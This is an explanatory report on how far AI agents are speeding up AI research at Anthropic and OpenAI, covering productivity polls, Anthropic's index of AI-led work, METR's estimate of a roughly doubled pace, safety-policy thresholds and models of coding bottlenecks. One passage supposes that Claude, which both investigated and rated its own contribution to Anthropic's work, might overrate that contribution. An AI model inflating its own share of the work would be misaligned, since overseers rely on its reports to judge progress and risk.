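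The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October 2026, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive in informal Slack polls, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People put little effort into their answers, and a gain for each person doesn't add up to the same gain for the company. The increase between polls may be more informative than the level if people exaggerated about as much both times.

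### How much of the work agents lead

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carry out these tasks and how much AI contributes. A separate copy of Claude rated the result on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI works entirely on its own). At AL4, where AI "leads", it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

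On the index, 26 per cent of the work in August was at AL4, up from under 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was at AL5.

Claude did both the investigating and the rating, so a tendency to overrate its own contribution could affect both stages. A scale with steps can also exaggerate a change. If Claude did a little under half of many tasks in February and a little over half in August, and the raters count anything over half as "most of a task", a modest improvement would move all of these tasks into the higher category. The index also measures a share of work, and choosing what to train next may be a very small part of that work.

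OpenAI relies more on records of how its staff use agents. In September it announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the median person in its research organization was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

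Inc. Russia, reporting on a letter that AISI's leaders sent to the British prime minister, says that the average OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour workdays of agent labour a day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. In September, the agents would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, not counting shares. But an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach still adds a workday to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says that an earlier version of the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

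People stepped in at least once in over half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. A short correction and a complete rescue both count as an intervention, so it is hard to say how much credit the agents deserve. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Open-ended tasks are probably over-represented among these, because it is often unclear whether open-ended work has succeeded.

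High-level planning was a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Plans take far fewer words than programs, so this somewhat understates the agents' role in planning, but OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. Agents have taken over some support work. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, and attendance has dropped so far that one team has stopped holding them.

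### How fast the models are improving

The feedback loop depends on how fast the models improve. Anthropic tracks this with its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many test scores into one scale. Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress.

In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic concluded that there had been no sustained doubling in the pace of AI development attributable to AI. According to thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the same card. The estimate in the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times.

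METR, an outside group given unusual access, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, headcount and training computation. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

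METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of it. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which alone would make the pace about 1.7 times the old one. This is less than a doubling, which helps explain how METR's result and the Opus 5.5 finding can both be right.

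Research itself may have sped up by more than the headline figure of 1.9 times. Suppose that better recipes and more computing power each brought half of Anthropic's earlier progress, and that the contribution from computing power kept growing at its old rate. Recipes would then have to be improving about 2.8 times as fast as before to produce that overall figure.

The estimate depends on the method, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times across METR's alternative analyses. With models from all developers included, it fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster.

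The result also relies on models the public has never used. thezvi argues that the released models alone fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that the internal models rule this out. The Indian Express reports that three of these internal models finished training between July and October. Outsiders can't check their scores, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

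If METR is right, systems that mostly assist people have already sped up progress a good deal. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous contributions. Clark and Ball would expect much the same, and it is hard to reconcile with any claim that systems without a person's ability to learn can bring only negligible gains. But the index covers well-specified tasks whose answers are easy to check. Models could have improved much more at these tasks than at open-ended work, and the index would not show it.

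A few days after METR's report, Anthropic changed its position on the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two of the company's documents. On 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the first is partly a forecast.

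METR had already questioned Anthropic's earlier judgement. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 have such wide margins of error that nobody can say with much confidence in which month a company passed 2.

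### Why eight times the code brings much less progress

Suppose an engineer spends half her time writing code and half on other work, such as designing experiments and reading results. Each project needs a fixed amount of both. If an agent writes all her code instantly, she can spend the whole day on the other work and finish twice as many projects. Her code output also doubles, but it can't rise further.

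A commenter on a post by METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues that at least one of the assumptions must be wrong for Anthropic's engineers, because they merge eight times as much code. They may be writing more code for each project, or choosing projects that consist mostly of code. Either way, the commenter argues, the additional code is probably worth less than the code they would have written anyway.

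Kwa argues that the eightfold rise is compatible with a much smaller speed-up in research, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree. The formula for labour and computing power from the previous section shows how this can happen. The first step is to apply it to coding and other work, with an elasticity of 1, so that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of everything else. If coding is a share c of the work, eight times the code multiplies an engineer's useful output by 8 to the power c. Applying the formula again to labour and computing power, with a weight of one third on labour and the number of chips unchanged, gives the effect on research.

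| Coding's share of the work | Useful output per engineer | Research done |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| One quarter | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| One tenth | 1.2 times | 1.07 times |

The shares are only illustrative, but every result in the last column is below METR's estimate. So if METR is right, faster coding probably isn't the whole explanation. Agents may also be saving a lot of time on running experiments and finding faults, as OpenAI's empty office hours suggest, or laboratories may be able to replace scarce chips with labour more easily than the formula assumes.

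Anthropic's human reviewers had become a bottleneck, and an automated reviewer now also reads every proposed change. In the company's test on old code, the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. That helps, because good engineers had missed those bugs. But a company that relied on such a reviewer alone would merge code faster and probably spend more time repairing it later.

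**Experiments and computing power.** In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. Its stock of chips also grew a great deal over that period, so AI agents can't explain the whole increase. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as the company removes other bottlenecks.

More experiments help less if nobody gets better at picking them. One contributor to the discussion of Kwa's post says that AI lets their team test product ideas more quickly and cheaply, but that they find good ones about as often as before. The same thing would happen in research if agents mostly tested ideas that people had previously given low priority. A laboratory could then run several times as many experiments and get only a little more out of them.

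Software companies outside AI research show a similar gap. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools raised developers' coding output far more than the number of software releases. Before releasing a product, a team has to decide what the product should do, test it and fix what users would complain about, and faster coding speeds up only part of this work. A laboratory training a new model goes through the same steps and also has to wait for chips.

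### What outsiders know

In October 2026, before METR's report came out, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organization, reviewed the public evidence in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*. They concluded that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no system a company has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They found it unclear how much AI is speeding up the work.

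They name three things that no leading laboratory reports systematically: how much of its work is automated, how much computing power goes to experiments directed by AI, and how much of the improvement in its models comes from ideas generated by AI. Anthropic's index and OpenAI's usage figures partly cover the first, but they are hard to compare. Figures on AI-generated ideas would be most relevant to the dispute about fluid intelligence, because they could distinguish a laboratory where AI carries out people's ideas faster from one where AI generates useful ideas itself. METR's estimate can't do this, since both laboratories would show the same rise in test scores.

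AISI, the British government's institute, is similarly cautious. In its primer of 30 November, it says that it is uncertain how far and how fast automation will go, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. In a letter to the prime minister published the same day, its leaders warned that using AI to build AI could substantially accelerate progress as early as 2027. According to Inc. Russia, they also acknowledged that this was conjecture and that much of their data came from developers' own assessments. AISI plans to propose voluntary industry standards, including some on openness about automated research.

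The letter says progress could be slowed by shortages of computing power and new training data, and by models' inability to interpret ambiguous results on their own. The last is close to what went wrong in the shadow evaluations. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding changed several times during the assessment. Forecasts have also been too low. thezvi recalls that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

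Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in November OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time. OpenAI proposed this measure, which doesn't depend on surveys or lines of code, as a way to track the pace of development, and asked other companies to publish theirs. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If several laboratories published it for the same text, outsiders could compare their rates of progress directly. But a model can also reach a lower perplexity because its developers used more chips, so the laboratories would have to publish their training computation as well. The measure would also leave out gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining, where agents that can generate and grade their own practice tasks may be helping most.
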